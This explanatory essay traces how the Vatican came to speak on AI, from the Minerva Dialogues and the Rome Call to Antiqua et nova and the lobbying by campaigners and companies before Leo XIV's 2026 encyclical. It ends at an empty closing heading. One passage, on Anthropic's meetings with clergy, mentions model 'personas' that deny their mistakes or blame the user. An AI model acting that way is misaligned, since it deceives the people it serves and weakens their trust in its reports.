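# Religious institutions in AI governance: the Vatican, AI safety campaigners and the use of stories in arguments about power

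## What is the Vatican, and how did it come to speak about AI?

"The Vatican" is the everyday name for the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church. It sits in Vatican City, an enclave of less than half a square kilometre inside Rome, and governs a church of about 1.4 billion members. Since 2020 it has become a prominent voice on artificial intelligence. Pope Francis asked for a binding treaty on AI, and his successor, Leo XIV, devoted the encyclical *Magnifica humanitas* to it in May 2026. Companies, governments and campaigners have tried to influence what the Church says about AI.

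### The Holy See and its documents

International law treats the Holy See as a sovereign body, distinct from Vatican City, the tiny state it occupies. It has diplomatic relations with more than 180 countries and is a permanent observer at the United Nations, where its delegates may speak but not vote. It has no economic power and no army beyond the pope's guard, so it cannot force a rule on an AI company or threaten a government that ignores it. But most governments will listen to it, and it has a network of parishes, schools, universities and hospitals across most of the world. In April 2026, Cardinal Blase Cupich, the archbishop of Chicago and an adviser to the pope, described the Church's role on AI as advisory, telling Elias Wachtel of The Atlantic, "We don't want to impose; we only propose."

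Several bodies speak for the Holy See, some with more authority than others. The pope has the last word on teaching and government. Under him, the Secretariat of State runs diplomacy and coordinates the rest of the administration. The dicasteries are departments, similar to government ministries. The two that matter most for AI are the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, which guards Catholic teaching, and the Dicastery for Culture and Education, which is responsible for universities and relations with science and the arts. The pontifical academies, which have less authority, bring scholars together, hold conferences and give advice. The Wall Street Journal's *Vatican Advisory Group Issues Call for AI Ethics* (2020) calls the Pontifical Academy for Life, which works on medicine, science and the sanctity of life, an "advisory body". A charter the academy drafts does not become Church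 teaching just because a pope welcomes it.

Vatican documents also differ in authority. A speech shows what a pope cares about and gives later texts something to quote, but it rarely settles a question. A doctrinal note comes from a dicastery, or Vatican department. If the pope expressly approves it, the note shares in his ordinary teaching authority under rules the doctrine office set out in 1990, though it remains the department's text. An encyclical is a formal teaching letter from the pope himself and among the most authoritative documents he issues. Catholics owe it serious assent, although no pope has claimed infallibility for an encyclical on social questions. Catholics are also less bound by how a text applies a principle than by the principle itself. Catholic doctrine holds that employers must respect their workers' dignity, but Catholics may argue about whether a given labour law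 serves that dignity well, and the same will be true of a given AI law.

### The vocabulary of the AI debate

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across all or nearly all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people in nearly all such tasks. AI safety campaigners are people and groups that press for limits on advanced AI because they fear it could escape human control or cause a catastrophe. One of the best known is the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit founded in 2014. In an open letter in March 2023, it asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.

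Concentration of power means that a few companies, states or individuals control AI and, through it, other people. Examples would be a firm that owns the AI systems everyone else must rent, or a government that can watch all its citizens at once. People argue about these dangers with figures and reasons, and also with narratives, which are accounts with actors, a sequence of events and a cause. "A few companies own most of the computing power" is a factual claim. It becomes part of a narrative when someone adds that these companies raced one another, ignored the warnings and lost control of what they had built, which also tells listeners whom to blame.

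### The Minerva Dialogues

The Church's talks with Silicon Valley began privately in 2016, when, Wachtel writes, the Vatican invited a group of prominent technologists to discuss AI ethics at Santa Maria sopra Minerva, the Roman church in whose convent Galileo had to renounce his astronomy in 1633. The meetings became annual and are known as the Minerva Dialogues. Éric Salobir, a French priest who helped to found them, had turned up on the doorstep of the venture capitalist Reid Hoffman in California to win him over. Hoffman, who calls himself a "mystical atheist", then recruited other executives. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Kevin Scott of Microsoft have attended.

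Hoffman recalls a session in which the group discussed whether AI might one day sentence criminals. He thought AI might judge better than people do if engineers could fix the technical faults. A Catholic participant interrupted to ask whether humans have a right to be judged by humans, a question that would remain however accurate AI became. Salobir says clergy and technologists run on "two different operating systems": technologists tend to weigh measurable consequences, while Catholic ethics also includes duties that people owe to one another whatever the outcome.

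Through the dialogues, technology executives could show that they took ethics seriously, and a church that had lost moral authority through scandal and secularisation could show that it still had something to offer. Wachtel concludes that Catholic thinkers seem to have real influence on prominent AI developers, but his evidence is largely what participants told him. The dialogues are private, Schmidt and Scott have said little about their visits, and outsiders cannot check which decisions, if any, were changed by a dialogue.

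The talks became partly public in September 2019, when two Vatican departments held a conference on the common good in the digital age. Fortune (2019) reported that Hoffman and representatives of Facebook and Mozilla attended. Pope Francis, who led the Church from 2013 to 2025, told the guests that if technological progress became an enemy of the common good, it would lead back to "a form of barbarism dictated by the law of the strongest" (Axios, *Catholic leaders call for ethical guidelines around AI*, 2020). He was concerned with power before the Vatican had issued any document on AI.

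### The Rome Call

Five months later, in Rome on 28 February, five people signed the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020). They were Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, the academy's president; Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft; John Kelly III, an executive vice president of IBM; Qu Dongyu, the director-general of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization; and Paola Pisano, Italy's minister of innovation. Some press reports also counted David Sassoli, the president of the European Parliament, as a signatory, but according to Rome Call's *The First Signatories* he attended and gave an address.

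The Call runs to a few pages under the headings of ethics, education and rights. Its signatories ask for "algor-ethics", by which they mean that developers should build ethical principles into a system from the start of its design. They name six:

- transparency: people must be able to understand AI systems;
- inclusion: the systems must take everyone's needs into account and discriminate against nobody;
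- responsibility: someone must always answer for what a machine does;
- impartiality: the systems must neither follow nor create bias;
- reliability;
- security and privacy.

The signatories also make some more specific requests. People should know when they are dealing with a machine. Lawmakers should consider a "duty of explanation", under which those affected by an algorithm's decision could learn its logic and purpose. The signatories also want new forms of regulation for technologies that put human rights at higher risk, such as facial recognition. The document does not mention AGI, loss of control or military AI.

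The Call also has no enforcement mechanism. It creates no body to inspect the signatories, sets no deadline and attaches no penalty to a breach. Its last page invites any organisation or individual to sign online or donate to the foundation that promotes it. Kahn (2020), in *In A.I., what would Jesus do?*, expected critics to find it vague, impractical and toothless, as they had found earlier charters. He identified vagueness in its requirement that AI systems be explainable "in principle". Some of the most effective machine-learning methods are very hard for anyone to interpret, and the Call does not specify whether the explanation should satisfy the engineer, the customer or the person affected by the decision. Microsoft had signed, shortly after winning a Pentagon cloud contract that would carry AI applications for war-fighting, but Facebook, Google and Amazon had not.

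Axios reported on the day of the signing that Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute at New York University, called such guidelines "ethics-washing", the use of ethical language in place of action. She wanted binding, detailed policies. The charge partly fits the Rome Call, since a company could sign it and change nothing. But the text also asks for regulation, and two large sellers of AI services signed it. A company that only wanted to keep lawmakers away would have had reason to avoid endorsing that request.

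The academy then took the Call to other faiths. On 10 July 2024, leaders from eleven world religions, including Buddhists, Hindus, Zoroastrians, Bahá'ís, Muslims and Jews, signed it in the Peace Memorial Park in Hiroshima. The academy organised the two-day meeting with Religions for Peace Japan, the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace and the Chief Rabbinate of Israel's commission for interreligious relations. The Vatican's press release, *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024), reports sixteen new signatories and more than 150 participants from thirteen nations, with Microsoft, IBM and Cisco present. The partners also issued a Hiroshima Appeal, asking people to use AI only for the good of humanity and the planet and calling for an immediate end to all armed conflicts.

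The site recalled a technology that had destroyed a city, but according to Word&Way's *In Hiroshima, the Vatican Joined Religious Leaders to Change the Narrative* (2024), participants talked less about apocalyptic threats than about what AI might contribute to peace. The organisers' largest claim, made in the Vatican press release, is that the Call now represents most people on the planet, because an estimated 85 per cent of people identify with a religion and leaders of all the major religions have signed. This deserves some suspicion, since a leader's signature is no evidence that believers have heard of the text, let alone that they agree with it. The eleven religions also broadened the Call without providing any means of enforcing it.

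### Francis turns to governments

By then Francis had begun to ask for more than voluntary principles. In March 2023 he received the participants in that year's Minerva meeting, which the Dicastery for Culture and Education had organised. They included people who ran technology companies. His *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the "Minerva Dialogues"* (2023) is mostly friendly. He said he was convinced that AI could contribute to humanity's future, and was reassured that many people in the field wanted to keep it centred on human beings. But he also said that digital technologies had so far widened differences in wealth and in "access to political and social influence". He asked, without giving an answer, whether national and international institutions were able to hold technology companies accountable for the effects of their products.

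Francis closed with the Tower of Babel, the Genesis story of a people who try to build a tower up to heaven. In his version, bricks took so much labour to make that everyone cried out when one fell, but nobody said anything when a worker fell. People often use Babel as a warning against the ambitions of science. Francis kept that warning but spent most of the story on the workers and what their employers valued.

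That December, Francis urged the international community to adopt a binding treaty regulating both the development and the use of AI, as Zengarini reported in *In World Peace Day message, Pope warns of risks of AI* (2023). He made the request in *Artificial Intelligence and Peace* (2023), his message for the Church's World Day of Peace on 1 January, which he addressed to heads of state and government as well as believers. Unlike the Rome Call, a treaty would bind the states that ratify it, and they could bind companies through their own law. Regulating development would also cover AI systems before they are put to use. But the message was only an appeal. Francis did not draft treaty articles, and the Holy See has no vote in the UN General Assembly to help advance a text.

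The Vatican does have access to political leaders. On 14 June 2024 Francis travelled to Borgo Egnazia in southern Italy and became the first pope to address the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, according to the Associated Press' *Pope Francis becomes the first pontiff to address the Group of Seven* (2024). He was also scheduled to meet the leaders of the United States, India, Brazil, Turkey, Kenya and Algeria that day. He gave his speech, *An exciting and fearsome tool* (Francis, 2024), at a session on AI to which the hosts had invited countries from outside the group. His central demand was for politics, according to a report published by the US Conference of Catholic Bishops, *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7* (2024). He said that many people find the word distasteful, and that some want to replace politics with economics or bend it to an ideology,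 but that the world cannot function without healthy politics and "political action is urgently needed" on AI. He was asking elected governments to take up a task that the Rome Call had shared among companies, churches and officials on equal terms.

### *Antiqua et nova*

These earlier statements were speeches, messages and a charter. The first long treatment of AI with doctrinal standing came on 28 January 2025, when the Vatican's dicasteries for doctrine and for culture issued *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a 117-paragraph note that Francis had approved two weeks earlier. Alexander Filipović, in an essay also titled *Antiqua et nova*, reads it as a single outline summarizing what the pope and various Vatican bodies had already said. The note is unusual for the doctrine office. *AI and the Vatican* contrasts it with the office's other notes of recent decades, which mostly corrected errors or restated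 truths of faith that the surrounding culture had put in doubt. The dicasteries wrote it primarily for parents, teachers, pastors and bishops, but hoped that others would read it too.

Much of the text concerns what intelligence is. For the dicasteries, human intelligence belongs to a whole person with a body, a history, relationships and a conscience, whereas AI performs tasks and can imitate some products of thought without thinking. They correctly describe AGI as a single system able to do any task within the scope of human intelligence. They call it hypothetical and note that some researchers expect it to lead to superintelligence. In a footnote they add that even a future AGI that seemed truly intelligent would "still remain functional in nature". Their main objection is to the idea that a machine that matched every human performance would therefore be the equal of a human being, and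 this objection does not depend on when or whether AGI arrives. The second passage on AGI leads into a warning against idolatry, in which the dicasteries write that people who look to AI for meaning end up worshipping their own work.

The dicasteries devote one paragraph, in the part on war, to existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or cripple it for good. They first repeat Francis's call to prohibit the use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and strike targets without a human decision for each attack. They then argue that it is a small step from machines that kill with precision to machines capable of large-scale destruction, and that some AI researchers therefore fear for "the survival of entire regions or even of humanity itself". They hold that this danger "demands serious attention". In the next paragraph, they add that although the theoretical risks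 deserve attention, the "more immediate and pressing concern" is what people with malicious intentions might do with the technology.

A separate passage on control comes closer to what AI safety researchers worry about. The dicasteries first maintain that AI systems ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them, even when nobody can reconstruct the path a system took. They then concede that, as models become more capable of learning independently, the human ability to keep control of them "may effectively diminish". If the first claim holds without exception, it is hard to see why reduced control would be a concern. The dicasteries ask how to make sure that AI systems serve people and do not turn against them, but they leave the question open and propose no pause in development or ban on AGI.

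The dicasteries are more definite about power in few hands. They write that control over mainstream AI applications by a few powerful companies "raises significant ethical concerns". They argue that no single person can oversee the vast datasets on which these systems run, so responsibility becomes hard to pin down. When nobody clearly answers for a system, its owners can use it for their own profit or to steer public opinion, and the dicasteries borrow a phrase from Francis about the manipulation of consciences and of the democratic process. They later make the economic argument that if a handful of corporations hold the applications, those corporations may keep the value that AI creates, leaving little for the businesses that use it. States appear mainly in the passages on war and surveillance. The dicasteries call surveillance unjustifiable when it is used to exploit people, restrict their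 freedom or benefit a few at the expense of the many, and they want regulators to guard against it.

The remedies in the note are general. The dicasteries say that humans must keep ultimate responsibility for decisions made with AI, and that regulation should hold every legal entity accountable for its use of AI. They also appeal to subsidiarity, the principle that decisions belong at the lowest level able to make them well, and ask families, companies, governments and international organisations each to act at their proper level. They see a danger in concentrated AI, but do not say whether anyone should break up, tax or license the companies whose power worries them.

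### A pope named Leo

Francis died in April 2025. On 8 May the cardinals elected Robert Prevost, who was born in Chicago and is the first pope from the United States, and he took the name Leo XIV. Two days later, The Atlantic reports, he said he had chosen the name partly because AI amounts to "another industrial revolution", bringing new challenges for "the defense of human dignity, justice, and labor". Leo XIII had answered the first industrial revolution with the encyclical *Rerum novarum* in 1891. A writer in Commonweal had already heard an echo of that title in *Antiqua et nova*, and credited the older document with launching modern Catholic social teaching, the Church's body of doctrine on work, property, the state and peace.

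*Rerum novarum*, Latin for "of new things", deals with the condition of industrial workers. Leo XIII wrote that a small number of very rich men had laid on the mass of the poor a yoke little better than slavery. He rejected the socialist remedy of abolishing private property, arguing that property was a natural right and that abolishing it would deprive workers of the chance to turn their wages into something of their own. He also argued that a wage was unjust if it could not support a frugal worker, even if the worker had freely agreed to it, because a man who accepts too little out of necessity is the victim of force. Workers had a right to form associations, he wrote, and the state had a duty to protect workers. The poor had a special claim on that protection because the rich have many ways to shield themselves. He asked for limits on working hours and child labour, and for rest on Sundays.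 Britain had had factories for more than a century when Leo XIII wrote this, whereas Leo XIV raised the comparison with AI two and a half years after the release of ChatGPT, on the third day of his pontificate.

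## Who lobbied the Vatican on AI before the encyclical, and for what?

When Leo took his name, technology companies had been courting the Vatican for about a decade, and AI safety campaigners had begun to do the same. Once an encyclical on AI was in prospect, they all had a specific text to try to influence. The campaigners wanted the Church to back limits on the most powerful systems, or at least to study them. The companies wanted Church officials to see them as responsible partners, and several preferred voluntary guidelines to binding law. "Lobbying" is a slightly unfair word for some of these contacts, because Church bodies had invited many of the visitors.

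### A request for a pause

Four days after Francis addressed the G7 in June 2024, Max Tegmark, president of FLI and a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), praised him for the speech. In *Future of Life Institute Statement on the Pope’s G7 AI Speech*, Tegmark (2024) supported the pope's call for urgent political action and took this to include a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and human control of future AI systems. Tegmark made a much larger request in person that autumn.

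On 24 October 2024 he spoke at a conference on ethical AI development at the headquarters of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, in the Vatican Gardens. Catholic News Service reported him as saying that the Church must argue for a pause on AGI and superintelligence, at least until somebody works out how to control such systems or align them, which means giving them aims that match people's. He wanted the Church to show "clear moral leadership", as he thought it had on human cloning.

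Another speaker, Taylor Black, a director at Microsoft, called AI a "fantastic opportunity" for the Church, because people in technology rarely think about the whole person and would have to go to the Church to learn how. Anthony Granado of the US bishops' conference worried about workers who might lose their jobs with nothing to fall back on. Catholic News Service reported no response from any Vatican official to the idea of a pause, and *Antiqua et nova*, which the dicasteries issued three months later, did not call for one.

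### The Human Fraternity group

In September 2025 Tegmark returned with allies. The Fratelli Tutti Foundation, a Vatican body, was holding its World Meeting on Human Fraternity, which included a round table on AI, according to Religion News Service's *Pope Leo urges ‘covenant of humanity’* (2025). A member of the AI group described its work in a newsletter, LeggeZero's *Our Appeal for the Future of AI (and Humans)* (2025). The journalist Riccardo Luna coordinated the group over about 100 days. Its members met online for several weeks, then met in Rome to write an appeal to the pope.

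Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known scientists who warn about advanced AI, attended in person. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, and the author Yuval Noah Harari followed online. The group also included people from outside the AI safety movement: Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who studies how AI systems already discriminate against vulnerable people; Nnenna Nwakanma, who campaigns for open access to the internet; Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who teaches moral theology; and several entrepreneurs and investors. In *What I Learned About Artificial Intelligence at the Vatican*, Boersch says he was invited on a friend's recommendation. The members argued over adjectives, commas and the meaning of "superintelligence".

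Their appeal, *Fraternity in the age of AI*, is dated 12 September and addressed to Leo, global leaders and "all people of good will". Under one of its eleven principles, on human control, they say governments should not allow the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and "clear and broad public consent". They also reject legal personhood for AI and want people, not machines, to make life-and-death decisions in war, policing, medicine and the courts. They ask for a binding international treaty and an independent oversight body with enforcement powers. The LeggeZero writer imagines a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with inspectors who could enter large AI laboratories.

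The drafters are less exact about concentrated power. They say early on that AI is already concentrating power in few hands, and they title one of their principles "No AI monopoly". Under that heading, however, they say only that nobody should monopolise the *benefits* of AI. A company could share those benefits generously and still own the systems everyone else depended on.

Trinity College Dublin's *Dr Abeba Birhane joins world leaders at AI summit at the Vatican* (2025) reports that Leo took part in the discussion and reaffirmed his predecessor's support for a single agreement on the use of AI. This account comes from a participant's university, and it describes much less than an endorsement of the appeal. Leo could support a treaty on how people use AI without wanting to stop anyone from developing superintelligence. The drafters called themselves an independent round table and addressed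 the appeal to the pope, so it carries none of his authority.

The meeting was still worthwhile for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which told some 44,000 subscribers about the appeal in its newsletter, *AI at the Vatican*. The newsletter also included Tegmark's complaint that a new pasta dish has to pass a safety check but a superintelligence does not.

### The statement on superintelligence

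On 22 October 2025, less than six weeks after the Rome appeal, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) launched a much shorter text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

The condition about scientific consensus also appears word for word in the September appeal, and the one about the public differs only slightly. Bengio, Russell, Hinton, Harari, Tegmark and Benanti contributed to both texts, so they probably carried the wording over. The new statement omits the appeal's treaty, oversight body and clause on monopoly. It also asks for less than Tegmark did at the Vatican in 2024, when he wanted to pause work on AGI as well as superintelligence. The new statement does not restrict AGI unless it becomes something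 stronger.

People disagreed about what to call the proposal. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), an FLI press release that its website now dates to March 2026, quotes Russell as saying it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He sees it as a demand for adequate safety measures before anyone builds something that its own developers consider dangerous. But the signatories chose the word "prohibition" and put the burden of proof on the developer. They do not specify who would judge whether scientists agree, or what share of the public would count as strong buy-in. This vagueness probably helped with recruitment, because people who think superintelligence can never be safe could sign, as could people who expect a solution within ten years. The signatories include Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump,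 and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The statement has more than 70,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition.

Benanti was the signatory with a Vatican connection. FLI called him "Papal AI Advisor", AFP called him the Vatican's AI expert, and Transformer ran the headline *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. But a month earlier, the LeggeZero writer, who had sat at a table with him, had introduced him as a former adviser to Francis. He taught at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome and served on a UN committee on AI. A reader who saw only Transformer's headline might easily have thought that Leo approved, though FLI did not claim that the Holy See had signed.

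### John-Clark Levin's letter

The best-documented attempt to reach Leo himself was more modest and came from John-Clark Levin, a research lead at Kurzweil Technologies. The company is the laboratory of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who also works for Google. Hart followed Levin's efforts in *The race to AGI-pill the pope* (The Verge, December 2025). In Silicon Valley slang, to "AGI-pill" someone is to convince them that AGI is a real possibility and may come soon.

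Levin flew to Rome shortly after Leo's election for a conference on AI ethics at the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, where he met others who wanted the Vatican to think about AGI. Back home, he assembled a loose network of about three dozen academics, scientists, policy researchers and priests, whom he half-jokingly called the "AI Avengers". They met online to plan how to get the Vatican's attention, to teach priests about the technology and to help the Holy See if it decided to work out a position.

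Levin wanted the Vatican to accept that AGI was possible and might be near, and to open a formal scientific consultation on it, probably under the Pontifical Academy of Sciences or its sister academy for the social sciences. "If you wait for perfect certainty, it's going to be too late to act," he told Hart. Experts from around the world would advise Leo, who would then draw his own conclusions. Francis had done something similar on climate change. Levin was not asking Leo for a pause, or even to take a side.

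He argued that the consultation had to be about AGI specifically, because treating AGI as one more topic within AI would miss its scale. He compared this to studying the Industrial Revolution by looking only at the spinning jenny, the machine that let one worker spin many threads at once. Hart writes that talk of AGI was notably absent from the Church's statements. That is true of Leo's speeches, but the dicasteries had discussed AGI in *Antiqua et nova*, though their main objection did not rest on any forecast. Levin, who said he was not suggesting any theological innovation, was concerned about consequences such as inequality, unrest and catastrophe, which depend heavily on how capable the machines become and when.

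Finding the right person to persuade was hard. Levin described cornering priests in Rome's ice-cream parlours to ask how the Vatican really worked. Months into the pontificate, he still could not tell which advisers Leo trusted most on AI, and other Catholics in the field told Hart the same. Levin did have some advantages. Leo had twice visited Levin's high school in California when he was still Robert Prevost, head of the Augustinian order, and Levin estimated that the people familiar with both Catholicism and AI safety could fit in an elevator.

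In November 2025 Levin returned for the Builders AI Forum, a two-day meeting at the Gregorian University for people who develop AI products for the Church's use. On 7 November a Jesuit priest read the participants a message from Leo XIV (2025), according to USCCB's *Pope Leo XIV urges Catholic technologists to spread the Gospel with AI* (2025). The pope hoped for AI that was "intelligent, relational and guided by love", and did not mention AGI. The workshops were about healthcare, education and robotics, so Levin organised his own dinner and a seminar on AGI. More people wanted to come to the dinner than the venue could hold.

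One seminar participant was invited to a group audience with Leo later that week and offered Levin a spare place. Levin prepared a one-page letter praising what Leo had done on AI, urging a formal consultation on AGI and offering the help of people who study it. He expected a few seconds with the pope and wanted to say something memorable, but officials merged two groups and moved them into a larger room, so there were no personal greetings. Levin gave his letter to one of the pope's secretaries, as protocol required, and expected at most a form reply.

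He told Hart that everyone he had spoken to at the Vatican had been receptive and that nobody had called him a heretic. That is weak evidence of progress, because officials can be polite to a visitor without being persuaded. He also had little time. Levin admitted that even a pope who was "bowled over" would need a long time to organise a consultation, and Leo published his encyclical only about six months later. Outsiders did not know when it would be published. Transformer's *Can the Pope spur meaningful action on AI?* listed suitable feast days between late December and late January, but the encyclical came out at the end of May.

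### What the companies wanted

For a June 2025 report, also available as Fox Business' *Pope Leo*, The Wall Street Journal interviewed nearly 30 executives, clergymen and people they had consulted. On the main policy question, the Vatican was pressing for a binding international treaty, while some chief executives wanted to avoid one and a number of companies favoured voluntary guidelines. The companies hoped to win over the Vatican as a moral authority and perhaps to steer its influence on governments.

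When Microsoft asked Archbishop Paglia in early 2019 to meet its president, Brad Smith, people in Paglia's office warned him that Smith wanted "the Vatican's stamp of approval" and that the meeting might be about sales. Paglia met him anyway, liked him and took him to see Francis. Just before that meeting, the pope asked who Smith was. Paglia truthfully said that Smith was a lawyer who helped immigrants, but didn't mention Microsoft because he "needed to make an emotional impact". Paglia and Smith went on to lay the groundwork for the Rome Call.

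Companies could also offer practical help, though it did not always work. Francis once mentioned to Eric Schmidt of Google that he could use help with a YouTube channel for young people. Schmidt sent a team to the Vatican for several weeks, but it grew frustrated with the slow bureaucracy, and the channel never appeared.

The contacts resumed as soon as Leo became pope. In June 2025 executives from Google, Meta, Anthropic, Cohere and Palantir attended a conference on AI, ethics and corporate governance at the Apostolic Palace. One of its two chairs, David Berger, was a partner at a law firm that advises some of the largest technology companies. The Vatican's speakers included Paglia, Benanti and a senior archbishop from the Secretariat of State, according to USCCB's *Pope*. Leo sent a written message, which Fortune (2025) took as a sign that he wanted companies and governments to accept ethical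 oversight.

He had also asked for calm and informed discussion, and that October about fifty people from universities, think tanks and technology companies met in Vatican City for that purpose. Turner, in *Pope Leo’s AI Moment*, notes drily that they "of course" produced a statement. Some visitors may have had reasons other than public relations. In *The Pope vs. Silicon Valley*, Newport recounts that the philosopher Meghan Sullivan went to a closed-door meeting at the Vatican that autumn and noticed one of the technology leaders at an optional morning Mass, in a suit and tie, quietly looking around the church.

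Harm to children soon became a common subject. In November 2025 Megan Garcia, whose son killed himself after interacting with a chatbot, spoke at an AI conference in Rome. Catholic News Agency's *Pope Leo XIV calls on Catholics to lead in ethical AI development* (2025) reports that her story moved the experts there. Child protection was also the stated reason for the best-known company visit, on 29 April 2026. Politico's *Silicon Valley Takes Its AI Pitch to Pope Leo* has the fullest account.

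Éric Salobir, a French priest who helped found the Minerva Dialogues, led representatives of Meta, Google and Amazon through St Peter's Square to meet Leo briefly. They then spent hours at the French embassy to the Holy See with Paolo Ruffini, the Vatican's most senior communications official. The companies had sent public-policy staff responsible for France, Italy and southern Europe. The discussion soon moved from children to what happens to human relationships when a machine is always available to talk. One participant, speaking anonymously, said that some company representatives seemed personally invested, while others kept to their talking points.

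These people are hard to sort into sides. Salobir, for example, advises the Holy See as an expert and also chairs the executive committee of the Human Technology Foundation, whose members include Google, Palantir and Qualcomm. In 2024 he helped launch an "observatory" with the French embassy for private exchanges between the industry and Vatican officials. He said at the 2024 conference that he hoped to put a few "drops" of virtue ethics into the industry's thinking. He may well be doing that, but the private exchanges also give the industry regular access to Vatican officials.

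Politico describes the visits as a quiet lobbying push but does not identify any sentence that a company asked Leo to include or leave out. By 29 April, 26 days before publication, it was probably too late to change much in a 42,000-word text. The companies may have had the more realistic aim of making sure that the officials who would explain and apply the encyclical already knew them and thought well of them.

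### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, instead asked clergy and theologians for advice about its own product. Jenkins, in *The Vatican and AI Brand Anthropic Are Working Together*, traces the contacts to an October 2025 email in which a colleague introduced Charles Camosy, a moral theologian at the Catholic University of America, to Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the company. Olah is an atheist but was looking for Catholic views on the ethics of AI. Camosy referred him to Brian Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University in California. In December Green visited the company with Brendan McGuire, a Silicon Valley priest and former engineer who advises the Vatican on technology.

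More meetings followed from January, some lasting several days. In April, about 15 Christian leaders met the programmers who work on Claude. Green recalls a long discussion of the "personas" a model can adopt, including bad ones that deny their mistakes or blame the user. Some of the guests suggested giving Claude something like the sacrament of confession. Green reasoned that a system trained on text from the internet may have seen so little forgiveness that it does not know forgiveness is possible. At other meetings, people from a wider range of faiths asked whether Claude has any moral status, how much human work AI should replace and what part AI should play in war.

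In January 2026, Anthropic published a "constitution" for Claude, its central document on the values it wants the model to have, and thanked Green, McGuire and Bishop Paul Tighe among the outside commenters. Tighe, a senior Vatican official, is secretary of the Dicastery for Culture and Education, one of the two departments that wrote *Antiqua et nova*. He commented on the constitution in the months when the AI industry was waiting for the pope's encyclical.

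Anthropic declined to comment to Jenkins, but others offered explanations of what it wanted. Camosy thought it was looking for institutions with worldwide "ethical heft", and Green thought its staff were curious whether religious traditions could help make Claude behave well more reliably. Some critics suspected "pope-washing", an attempt to use the Church's good name to make customers overlook other things the company had done. A company could have all of these motives at once.

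Anthropic did get one visible benefit, which was Catholic support in its legal dispute with the US Defense Department. The department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to let the government use Claude for autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026 Camosy organised a brief to the court in which Catholic moral theologians took the company's side. They had their own grounds, since Francis and the dicasteries had already condemned autonomous weapons. But Camosy, one of the main witnesses to Anthropic's sincerity, had also publicly taken its side in court.

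The Vatican initiated some of the contact. Fortune (2026) explains Olah's later invitation to the launch as part of the Vatican's own ten-year effort to engage Silicon Valley. ChinaTalk's *Render Unto Caesar, Not Unto Claude* (2026) guesses that Anthropic explained to the Church how AI works but did not direct what it said, and notes that parts of the encyclical criticise companies like Anthropic. Hale (2026), in *NYT*, summarises a New York Times report that is consistent with this. According to the report, Olah saw the text a few days before its release and proposed pulling out of the launch over its passages on machine consciousness, but Leo did not give way. If the report is right, Anthropic had better access than Levin ever got but still could not get the passages changed.

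OpenAI's dealings with the clergy are less well documented. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had a private audience with Francis, and in May 2026 its head of country relations, the former British chancellor George Osborne, discussed the future of work with Tighe, including the risk that AI would deepen inequality. There is no sign that OpenAI brought clergy together with its programmers as Anthropic did.

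### The embassies

Osborne was speaking at one of a series of events about AI and work that the US embassy to the Holy See held in early May 2026, with support from the embassies of Australia, Britain, Japan and Taiwan. The invitation was a little surprising, because Trump had said in April that he was "not a big fan" of the pope. His administration had also withdrawn the previous government's AI rules and attacked Europe for making binding ones, while the Vatican was asking for a treaty.

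Noam Yuchtman, an economist who spoke at one of the events, told Politico that the outreach was meant at least partly to show the Vatican that some people and companies take an ethical approach to AI. If so, the embassy was conveying much the same message as the companies and giving them a respectable platform. Politico's report, the main public evidence for these contacts, does not describe what American diplomats told Vatican officials in private. Vice-President JD Vance, a Catholic convert, said in May that the encyclical would be "very, very important" and that he would probably agree with some of it and disagree with the rest.

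France wanted help with a specific task, its work on digital policy at the G7. Its high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, attended the meeting of 29 April, and the participants afterwards sent a summary to the French minister for AI to inform that work. In this case the Vatican's guests were supposed to influence a government, which may be more useful to the Church than having them influence the Vatican, because the Church cannot pass laws outside Vatican City.

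### What outsiders cannot check

Most of what is known about these meetings comes from attendees, who have reasons to make them sound important. Levin told Hart that big technology companies had been "flooding into the Vatican" to press their own priorities on AGI. Hart found this credible, given the companies' record elsewhere, but could not verify it. Levin had a motive for saying it, since heavy corporate lobbying made his own work look more urgent. Politico relied on interviews with seven people, some of whom would not give their names. TechCentral.ie (2026) and the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, in *Lobby la Sfântul Scaun*, also ran the story, but both credit Politico, so they do not confirm it independently.

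Even less is known about the drafting. Politico reported that cardinals, experts and businesses all contributed to the preparation of the encyclical, but there is no public list of who sent what. Leo also had advisers who did not need to lobby him, such as the anthropologist Marcelo Suárez-Orozco, a member of the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences, who appears in Science Friday's *Pope Leo’s encyclical on AI, and the Vatican science advisors* (2026). A passage on child safety or autonomous weapons could therefore have come from a company, a campaigner, an academy or Francis's earlier statements.

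The requests that failed are easier to identify. When the encyclical was released, Field noted in *The Pope isn't AGI-pilled* that Leo had not mentioned superintelligent AI. Tegmark had spent a year and a half asking the Church to help stop it, and Levin had only wanted the pope to take the possibility of AGI seriously enough to study it.

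## What does the encyclical say about AI and power?

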